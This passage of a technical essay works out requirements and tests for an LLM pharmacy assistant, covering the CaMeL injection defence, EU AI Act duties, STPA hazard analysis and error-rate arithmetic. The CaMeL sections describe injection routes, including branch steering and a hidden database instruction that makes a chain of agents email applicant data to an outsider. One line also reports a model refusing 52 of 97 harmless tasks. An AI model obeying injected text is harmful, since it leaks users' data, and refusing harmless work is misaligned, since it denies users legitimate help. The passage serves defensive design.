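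Ordinary tool-use scores are weak evidence of how well a model plans ahead, because most agents in such tests see each result before choosing the next step. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact output format to each tool's description, since a planner can't write code to read a result of unknown form. Without those formats, a planning score would partly measure the pharmacy's documentation. Fable 5 also refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks in one part of the study, perhaps because the setting resembled an attack. The developer should count such refusals separately, as they may not occur in her product.

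She should include tasks in which the customer wants the assistant to follow somebody else's instructions, such as "do what the clinic's email asks". *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that contains helpful instructions from third parties and tasks that require the assistant to plan as it works. These are the hardest cases for CaMeL because its planner isn't allowed to read the text containing the information that should shape the plan.

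### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but it doesn't ensure that an answer is true. If a forged email gives a wrong dose and the customer asks for a summary, the assistant may repeat the dose without breaking any rule. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a customer who wants to cause harm.

Untrusted text can still influence which part of a plan the agent carries out. If the plan is "order the medicine if the email says it is urgent, otherwise ask the pharmacist", an attacker can choose the first branch by writing that it is urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because the plan already included both outcomes. The pharmacy might well consider it a violation. The current interpreter can also miss that an untrusted condition determined a value, and so treat the value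 as trusted.

The guarantee also does not extend from a single agent to a group of agents. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration, one agent fetched data about job applicants from a database, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. A hidden instruction in the database reached the coordinating agent without changing any plan. The coordinator then included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added an email to an outsider.

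The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. So a supplier can truthfully say that each agent is secure even when the product isn't. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any model, and the additional loss on AssetOpsBench averaged 3.2 points.

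CaMeL also can't naturally express rules about the order of events, such as "every incident that the agent opens must be resolved or passed on before it finishes", because its policies check one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, and can report a violation to the planner so that it can repair the plan. In a test on security incidents, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The test provides little evidence of how common such plans are, because Nikolaou and colleagues wrote the seven to show what CaMeL can't express.

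The separation creates the most worrying gap for the pharmacy. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The plan continued because the planner had no information about the substitution. If the pharmacy's leaflet search returned the leaflet for a different strength of the same medicine, a CaMeL assistant could pass on the wrong dose in the same way. The developer would have to write a check for such substitutions into the plan or the tool, then repeat her tests for dangerous answers. Moving the security requirement to the architecture can therefore improve security but use up some of the error budget for safety.

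### Using both

Developers can combine these approaches. *AgentSys* (2026) sorts defences into robust models, detectors and control by the surrounding system, and treats the three as complementary. It argues that better instruction-following makes models more susceptible to injection. Recent results don't fit that claim very well, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are both more capable and more resistant to injection than their predecessors, but training against such attacks may explain much of that resistance.

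*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues for designing model and system defences together. It considers perfect security unattainable for general-purpose agents, and aims to stop low-effort attacks and make others require more resources, while keeping the agent useful. Moving some decisions from the model into explicit policies also lets people inspect those decisions.

Tests of Anthropic's browser agents show how much a second layer can reduce successful attacks. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the model alone. With improved safeguards, 1.4% succeeded. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the rate from 31.5% to 0.5% in a later test of Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards make successful attacks less common, but they don't rule out an action as a policy can.

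Other system-level defences differ in the same way. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested four of them together on a system of six agents, and the injection success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Limiting each agent to the tools its role requires eliminated attacks in which an agent gains powers it shouldn't have. Looking for unusual messages between agents caught 84% of another kind of attack. The pharmacy could get a similar benefit with little effort by giving its assistant no tool for changing a delivery address.

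For the rest, the developer could split the requirement by type of action. The model could work freely while it only reads and answers, but the assistant would need a fixed plan before it ordered anything or sent a message. The planner would have to start again from the customer's own words, because a summary of the conversation could include the attacker's text, as it did between the three agents. The resistance score would still matter for the answers, where an injected sentence can change a dose. Its threshold would come from the limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000 instead of the limit on wrong orders.

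## The EU AI Act: dividing duties between model provider and system provider

The pharmacy can choose how much of a security requirement its model has to meet, but it can't choose who is legally responsible for the result. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024) sets separate duties for providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under the Act, the pharmacy can demand mostly documentation from its model provider, and that documentation may not include the test results the pharmacy needs.

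### Who owes what

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment (Article 6(1) and Annex I). It can also be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area such as education, employment or law enforcement (Article 6(2) and Annex III).

Whether the pharmacy's assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. If it only repeats official leaflets, it probably isn't, and the Act requires little more than telling customers they are talking to a machine. If it works out doses for individual customers, it could count as a medical device, which would most likely make it high-risk. The rest of this example assumes that it is both.

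| Who | Duty | Where in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | risk management | Article 9 |
| | data quality, technical documentation, logs | Articles 10 to 12, Annex IV |
| | instructions for those who use the system | Article 13 |
| | human oversight | Article 14 |
| | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| Provider of any general-purpose model | documentation for authorities, including evaluation results | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
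| | information for companies that build on the model | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
| | copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, in addition | evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Article 55 |

A provider is a company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The pharmacy is therefore the provider of the assistant, although another company trained the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The pharmacy is an integrator and, because it also uses the assistant, a deployer.

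A pharmacy that trained the model further could also become a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers companies to guidelines that set a rough threshold for this: further training that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A pharmacy is unlikely to reach that threshold.

The chapter on models covers only general-purpose ones. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act does not regulate single-task models in their own right. A company that sold the pharmacy a network for recognising pills in photographs would have no duties under that chapter.

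### Robustness, from the assistant to the model

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout its lifecycle. Under Article 15(4), the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people. The article gives no numerical levels for any of these requirements.

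Nolte and colleagues read robustness in the Act as protection against accidents and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks. On this reading, a misspelt drug name comes under Article 15(4) and an injected instruction under Article 15(5). A customer's request for advice on how to poison somebody fits neither well, because Article 15(5) concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a weakness in the system. The pharmacy would have to address that request under Article 9, which requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

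Nolte and colleagues also find a mismatch between the law and the research that should help companies follow it. Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most machine learning research on robustness is about models. The article also doesn't specify what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of doses right when customers spell correctly and 97% when they don't. The developer could report robustness as 97% or, following ISO/IEC 25059's definition, as the drop of 2 percentage points.

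Article 15(4) allows a provider to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so the pharmacy may not need a robust model. The assistant could check every drug name against a list and ask the customer when there is no match. To decide whether that is enough, the developer still needs to know how the model behaves when a misspelling gets past this check.

Her legal claim to that information is in Article 53(1)(b). According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model provider must give integrators information that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations. The minimum content is in *Annex XII*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. For the misspelt drug names, it provides the following:

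| What the developer needs | In the Annex XII minimum? | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| format and maximum size of inputs | yes | model provider |
| type and origin of the test data | yes, where applicable | model provider |
| error rate on misspelt words, by language | no | model provider, if it has run such a test |
| known ways in which the model fails | not listed | model provider |
| access for her own tests before she commits to the model | no | model provider |
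| error rate with the pharmacy's leaflets and instructions | no | only the pharmacy |

So the developer may learn where the test data came from without learning how the model scored on them. Evaluation results belong in the documentation that the provider keeps for authorities to request. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and the developer could argue that she can't understand the model's limitations without some results. The provider could reply that the results are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

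The Act requires more disclosure further down the supply chain. If a hospital used the finished assistant, Article 13(3) would require the pharmacy to state the level of robustness it had tested. The pharmacy has no equally explicit right to that information about the model.

More disclosure would fix only part of this. The model provider can't supply the result in the last row of the table because it depends on the scaffold and the customers, as Crnkovic and colleagues' formula for usage-dependent properties would predict.

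### A written agreement

The developer may get more from a contract. Article 25(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), strengthened this duty by adding AI models to the paragraph by name and making breaches subject to the fines in Article 99(4). For large companies, these fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

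If the pharmacy instead gives a finished chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, the pharmacy becomes the provider of the high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing, which is close to what the developer wants. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious company has good reason to include this in its terms.

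Article 53(2) exempts providers of models with freely available weights from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. A company that gives its weights away may therefore owe the pharmacy no documentation but still need a written agreement with it. It is hard to imagine such an agreement if the pharmacy simply downloaded the file.

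If a model provider doesn't supply the required documentation, the pharmacy can complain to the European Commission using the form in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints can't be anonymous and must include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, so it wouldn't help in a dispute over the written agreement.

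### The Code of Practice and model evaluations

Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, but it doesn't mention robustness. Roughly, a model has systemic risk if its advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

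The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, goes into more detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators must make a serious attempt to bring out the model's full capabilities, so that a weak test doesn't make a dangerous model look harmless.

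The evaluations must also reflect, to some extent, the systems the model will be part of. Signatories have to match the expected context of use, for example by testing the model with equivalent scaffolds and tools. They determine that context from the integrations they plan for the model and those they know of for similar models. A company that expects its model to run browser agents therefore can't test it only as a plain chatbot.

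This is a sensible response to the problem Vishwarupe and colleagues described, but it applies to kinds of systems. Nobody has to test the model with the pharmacy's leaflets, and a wrong dose is not one of the four risks. The developer would learn more from the results about the poisoner than about the misspelt drug name. Signatories also define their own risk tiers, much as the company does in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

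The Code's transparency chapter may be more useful to her. Signatories promise to answer integrators' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. She could ask for error rates on misspelt words, but the provider can't send them if it has never measured them.

The Code has limited legal force. Model providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, and those who don't follow it must show that they comply by other adequate means. But following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat a company that follows a standard as compliant with the rules it covers. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

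### Dates and standards in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. In December 2026, the timetable is as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | general provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | most other rules; the Commission can fine model providers |
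| 2 December 2026 | new prohibitions on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or sexual abuse material of children |
| 2 December 2027 | rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | rules for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I |

If the assistant is a medical device, the last date applies to it. Until then, Articles 9 to 15 and Article 25 don't bind the pharmacy, so the written agreement isn't required. For now, the developer has to rely on Article 53 and whatever she can negotiate.

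She may have even longer, because a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear from the text whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change. If it does, the pharmacy could come under all of these rules at once because the model provider decided to retire the old model.

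The rules may also change for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, including those in Article 15.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into technical requirements and test methods. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The others, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development. The European edition of ISO/IEC 25059 therefore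 gives no presumption of conformity so far.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, but this is a much weaker duty than setting a required score.

### Legal duties and numerical shares

The Act makes the pharmacy solely responsible for the assistant's robustness, even when a failure starts in the model. The model provider has a separate duty to supply information, so it may have complied fully with Article 53 even if the model misreads a drug name and a customer is harmed. In the aircraft braking system, by contrast, each component received a share of one failure budget.

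The Act does call for numbers in one place, Article 9(8), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined beforehand and suit its purpose. AIST and IMDA have a similar rule of setting thresholds before testing. The pharmacy's limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000 could be such a threshold. But Article 9 lets the provider choose the value and doesn't require it to derive a share of that value for the model.

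The new prohibitions apply the same approach to misuse. They cover image generators made for the banned purposes and any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, lists possible safeguards. Some change the model, such as data cleaning and refusal training, while filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection are among those that belong to the system around it. Together the safeguards must demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but the law doesn't specify how much each should contribute or what likelihood is low enough.

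The AI Act covers toys, medical devices and software for marking exams, so it cannot reasonably set one error rate for all of them. Aviation regulators could set numerical limits because they were writing for a single industry. Standards for particular products might set similar limits, since the Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together.

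Until then, the written agreement is probably the best place for a numerical share. For example, the pharmacy and its model provider could agree that the model may confuse at most 1 in 10,000 misspelt drug names on a test set that both have approved. But a pharmacy has little bargaining power against a large model provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template terms for such agreements, but it doesn't have to, and their use would be voluntary.

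## A worked allocation for a pharmacy assistant

The same derivation can produce the numbers needed for a written agreement between the pharmacy and its model provider and for the developer's choice of tests. The pharmacy and its figures are invented, but similar products exist. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for questions about medication.

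The assistant answers questions from approved leaflets. The scaffold finds the leaflet and gives it to a language model, which drafts an answer. A dose checker, which is ordinary rule-based software, blocks the draft if it contains a dose above the leaflet's maximum. A pharmacist takes over when the checker blocks a draft or the model flags a question as needing a person. The assistant has no tool for placing orders, and it reads only leaflets and customers' messages.

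The pharmacy's old limit of one dangerous answer in 100,000 was a round number. The pharmacy now bases its limit on the 20,000 dose questions it expects each year, and will tolerate an average of one dangerous answer a year reaching a customer uncaught. The new limit is therefore 1 in 20,000, five times the old one. Because this is an average, a pharmacy exactly at the limit would have two or more such answers in about one year out of four.

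### Looking for forgotten requirements

Now that she has a definite design, the developer first goes through the forty sub-characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010 again. Under capacity, she asks how many conversations the pharmacists can take over on the busiest day. Under user error protection, she adds that if a customer confuses milligrams with millilitres, the assistant should ask a question instead of giving a dose.

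The list is worth making and takes an afternoon. But it doesn't show how a dangerous dose could get past the model, the checker and the pharmacist, so the developer also needs a hazard analysis.

### Finding hazards with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it. Analysts use it to find accidents that can happen when every part works as specified, as well as those that happen when something breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its sensors produced false signals when the landing legs unfolded, and the software treated these as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software's requirements didn't cover them.

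The method has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as the death or injury of a customer. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. The pharmacy has two main ones: the assistant shows a customer a dangerous dose, or a customer in danger waits too long for a pharmacist. Each hazard, turned around, becomes a constraint that the system must satisfy.
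2. **Control structure.** The developer draws who can act on what. The model drafts answers and refers customers, the checker blocks drafts, and the pharmacist takes over. Customers' messages and the logs provide feedback.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, she considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** She works out why an unsafe action might happen, and why a correct action might have no effect. For example, the model may refer a customer correctly, but the customer closes the chat before the pharmacist joins.

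The third step produces the most test ideas for the pharmacy:

| How the action can be unsafe | The model refers the customer | The checker blocks a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | a customer mentions a double dose in passing, and the model only answers the question | the dose is below the maximum, but the customer has kidney disease |
| Harmful when taken | the model refers so many simple questions that urgent ones have to wait | the draft warns that eight tablets are too many, and the checker blocks the warning because of the eight |
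| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | the model refers the customer only after three more questions | the chat window displays the draft word by word, so the customer reads the dose before the checker has finished |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | the model starts answering again before the pharmacist has joined | not applicable, because a block is a single event |

The problem with the chat window would make even a perfect checker ineffective, and no benchmark of the model would reveal it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports a similar hazard in a tool for safety engineers that combines a language model, validators and an on-call engineer. The tool could email a report while validation errors were unresolved.

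People can also act unsafely. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to both clinicians and their diagnostic software, and includes over-reliance on the software among the causes of unsafe actions. Similarly, a busy pharmacist might approve a blocked draft without opening the leaflet.

Researchers had already tried the method on generative models. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that the method's main steps apply readily, with a few adaptations. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o to help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 groups of people with an interest in the assistant, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. GPT-4o could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. One of the less obvious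 hazards was recommending a trail during dangerous conditions.

A list of 50 is still long, since Leveson and Thomas advise no more than about ten hazards at the system level. Hong, Timperley and Kästner designed controls for only three of theirs. A language model helps with coverage, but people have to decide which hazards matter. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also warn that different analysts would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards. The developer should probably ask a pharmacist to repeat the third step independently and compare the results.

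Some of the resulting requirements don't need a model evaluation. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a calendar assistant that reschedules meetings. They turned the requirement to tell everyone invited about a change into a rule that an email to each person must directly follow every update. They want software outside the model to enforce such rules, but so far they have checked this only in a formal model of the system, where it worked.

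The pharmacy can use the same kind of rule, requiring a referral directly after every blocked draft. Ordinary code can enforce this, so the developer doesn't have to test whether the model makes the referral.

### What has to be true outside the assistant

STPA gives the developer constraints on the whole assistant and on its controllers. To check that the component requirements together are sufficient, she can use a condition from *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995). The paper's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so entries must never outnumber coins.

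The computer that controls the turnstile can't detect entries. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock it. Jackson and Zave therefore rely on facts about the turnstile: every entry follows a push, nobody can push a locked barrier, and at least 760 milliseconds pass between two pushes. The computer then meets the requirement if it locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins. In general,

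$$E, S \vdash R$$

where $R$ is the requirement, $S$ is the specification of the machine, and $E$ describes properties of the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $E$ and $S$.

If $E$ is false, a machine can meet its specification and still fail. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software allowed reverse thrust only after signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed showed that it had landed. On a very wet runway the wheels slid over the water, the pilots couldn't activate reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same condition to machine learning and recommends writing the assumptions down, because they may be incomplete or change over time.

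The pharmacy's assistant has the turnstile's problem. It can't observe what customers swallow, only what it shows them, so the developer has to replace "no customer takes a dangerous dose because of the assistant" with a limit on dangerous answers. She can then split $S$ among the components:

| Statement | Whose responsibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The approved leaflets are correct and current | environment | the pharmacy's procedure for new leaflets |
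| Customers name the medicine they have and understand the answer | environment | trial with customers |
| The scaffold finds the right leaflet | scaffold | system test |
| With the right leaflet, the model drafts dangerous answers to at most a share $e$ of dose questions | model | model evaluation |
| The checker stops at least a share $c$ of those drafts | checker | tests on errors the model really makes |
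| A blocked draft never reaches the customer, and a pharmacist takes over in time | scaffold, chat window and pharmacists | system test |

Writing out the environment assumptions also shows the developer which ones she can't defend. She might have assumed, for instance, that parents always say when a question is about a child. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recommends adding a requirement when an assumption can't be justified. Here, she could require the scaffold to ask for the patient's age before answering any question about a dose. She would then need to test whether customers answer that question instead of how well the model guesses ages.

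### Dividing the limit between the model and the checker

Jackson and Zave's condition is a matter of logic, whereas the pharmacy's requirement is a rate. The last step is therefore arithmetic. If $r$ is the share of dose questions that lead to an uncaught dangerous answer, then

$$r = e\,(1 - c)$$

With $r$ at 5 in 100,000 and a checker that stops 99% of dangerous drafts, the model can draft dangerous answers to at most 0.5% of dose questions. At that limit, it would produce 100 dangerous drafts a year, and the checker would have to stop 99 of them. If the checker stops only 90%, the model's limit falls to 0.05%. Without a checker, the limit is 0.005%, the same as for the whole assistant.

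Leveson and Thomas might well object to this calculation. They argue that only random failures have a probability, and that software and human failures aren't random. Their objection doesn't rule out an average error rate, because the randomness can come from which questions customers ask, as it came from the camera images for Pai's aircraft brake. But the objection is a good reason not to assign a probability to a design fault like the one in the chat window. That fault affects every answer, so the pharmacy has to fix it.

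Their conditions for analysing parts separately are harder to satisfy. The parts must act the same alone as they do together, and there must be no feedback loops between them. Suppose the scaffold sends each blocked draft back to the model, for up to five attempts. If the model gets a question wrong every time and the checker misses 1% of its drafts at random, a dangerous answer gets through in 4.9% of these cases instead of 1%. Neither component has become worse, but the assistant lets through almost five times its limit. The pharmacy therefore sends blocked drafts to a pharmacist instead of back to the model.

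The parts can also fail together. If the scaffold fetches the wrong leaflet, the checker compares the dose with the wrong maximum. If this happens in 1 of 10,000 dose questions and leads to a dangerous answer each time, these errors alone amount to twice the limit, even if the model makes no mistakes. The assistant should therefore ask customers to confirm the medicine and strength before it gives a dose. The simple formula doesn't account for such errors, so a more careful team would reserve part of the limit for them.

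### How many questions a test needs

Patel and Jung's formula for tests without a failure also gives the number of questions the developer needs. If the model's true rate of dangerous drafts is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent questions produce no dangerous draft is $(1-p)^n$. The formula gives the $n$ that makes this chance at most 5%, which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small. People who study drug side effects call this approximation the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* describes as more flexible.

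| Dangerous drafts that the checker stops | Highest acceptable rate for the model | Test questions needed, with no dangerous draft |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| none (no checker) | 0.005% | 59,914 |

At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist could mark the smallest test in about 20 hours and the largest in about 2,000. Whether the test is practical therefore depends on the product's design. The developer can reduce the marking time by asking for doses in a form that a script can compare with the leaflet. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes a similar approach, in which the system specifies for each question whether the answer should be a whole number, a list or free text.

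All three sample sizes assume that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask. Suppose 10% of dose questions concern children, and the model gets 10% of those dangerously wrong and all other dose questions right. Its true error rate is 1%, twice the limit. The model would make no errors on a test of 598 questions about adults. On a random sample of 598 dose questions, it would make about six errors on average and would pass less than once in 400 attempts.

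A model can also pass overall but do worse for one group of users. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If 60 of the 598 questions are in Polish and none fails, the error rate in Polish could still be about 5%. The pharmacy doesn't want Polish speakers to face a higher risk than everyone else, so it requires the full 598 questions for each language. Ten rewordings of the same 60 questions wouldn't be enough, because a model that gets one wording wrong will often get the others wrong too.

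Because the 598-question test allows no failures, a model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the maximum acceptable rate, would still fail it 45% of the time. The developer could instead use 947 questions and allow one failure. That test gives the same confidence, and this model would pass it about three times out of four. She has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results. If she corrects the instructions after a failure, she also needs new questions, since passing the old ones would show only that she had fixed those.

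### Evidence for the checker

The figure of 598 depends on the claim that the checker stops 99% of dangerous drafts, which also needs evidence. By the same formula, the checker would have to stop 299 out of 299 dangerous drafts. If these drafts have to be errors the model makes on ordinary questions, and it makes them at a rate of 0.5%, the developer needs about 59,800 questions to collect them, almost exactly the number she would need to test the assistant without dividing the limit.

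Allocation therefore saves work only if she can test the checker with less work. Part of this is easy, because a script can take every leaflet, generate doses above the maximum, and confirm that the checker blocks them all. But the model's real errors may differ from these invented ones. Suppose that of 100 dangerous drafts the model really produces, 90 contain a dose above the maximum and 10 contain a permitted dose that is dangerous for a customer with kidney disease. The checker would pass the script's test but stop only 90% of the real errors. The model would then need to pass the test with 5,990 questions.

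The developer can collect real errors faster by using difficult questions. If the model gets 10% of them wrong, about 3,000 questions yield 299 errors. These may differ from errors on ordinary questions, so she should sort them by cause and look for kinds the checker can't detect. She might then add a rule that sends every customer who mentions kidney disease to the pharmacist. Finding and fixing such errors seems the most valuable part of the exercise, because it improves the assistant even if the 99% estimate remains uncertain.

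### The tests to keep

The derivation gives her a reason to ignore most of the benchmark table she started with. The model doesn't need to remember doses, because the leaflet contains them. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* provides some evidence that leaflets can narrow the difference between models. Sixty-two health professionals rated instructions for taking medicines. ChatGPT-4.0 had a median score of 88.4, and a small Llama model scored 66.5 without leaflets and 79.9 with them. The small model's improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the scores measure general quality rather than dangerous errors. Still, a comparison without leaflets would have been a poor guide to how the models would perform in this assistant.

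Referral needs its own limits. Suppose 200 customers a year describe a possible overdose, and the pharmacy tolerates one missed referral among them. The tolerated failure rate is again 0.5%, so the model has to recognise all of 598 such messages. A model could pass that test by referring everybody, so needless referrals need a limit too. If the pharmacists have time for 2,000 of them a year, the model may refer at most 10% of ordinary dose questions.

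Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT, so the developer repeats the dose test late in a conversation. She could drop the repeat test if the scaffold gave the model only the leaflet, the latest question and the patient's details each time. She would then have to test whether the scaffold passes on everything relevant that the customer mentioned earlier.

| Candidate evaluation | Requirement it serves | Keep or drop | Pass mark | What needs a system test |
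|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams and other general knowledge | none, because doses come from leaflets | drop | none | nothing |
| Mathematics and coding | none | drop | none | nothing |
| Dose questions with the right leaflet | limit on dangerous answers | keep | no dangerous draft in 598, if the checker stops 99% | whether the scaffold finds the right leaflet and blocked drafts stay hidden |
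| Paraphrases and misspelt drug names | the same limit, however customers ask | keep | no dangerous draft in 598 different questions | whether a misspelt name leads to the right leaflet |
| Other languages | the same limit in each language offered | keep | no dangerous draft in 598 per language | whether the checker recognises doses written in that language |
| Long conversations, including customers who insist on a wrong dose | the same limit late in a conversation | keep | no dangerous draft in 598 conversations | whether the model still receives the leaflet and the patient's age |
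| Referral of possible overdoses | at most one missed overdose a year | keep | all of 598 urgent messages referred | whether a pharmacist joins in time |
| Needless referrals | pharmacists' capacity | keep | at most 10% of ordinary dose questions | waiting times on the busiest day |
| Resistance to harmful requests | no material help for a poisoner beyond the leaflets | keep | depends on the pharmacy's limit on misuse | attacks with every safeguard switched on |
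| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | none, while the assistant reads only approved leaflets and can't place orders | drop | none | whether anyone else can change a leaflet |
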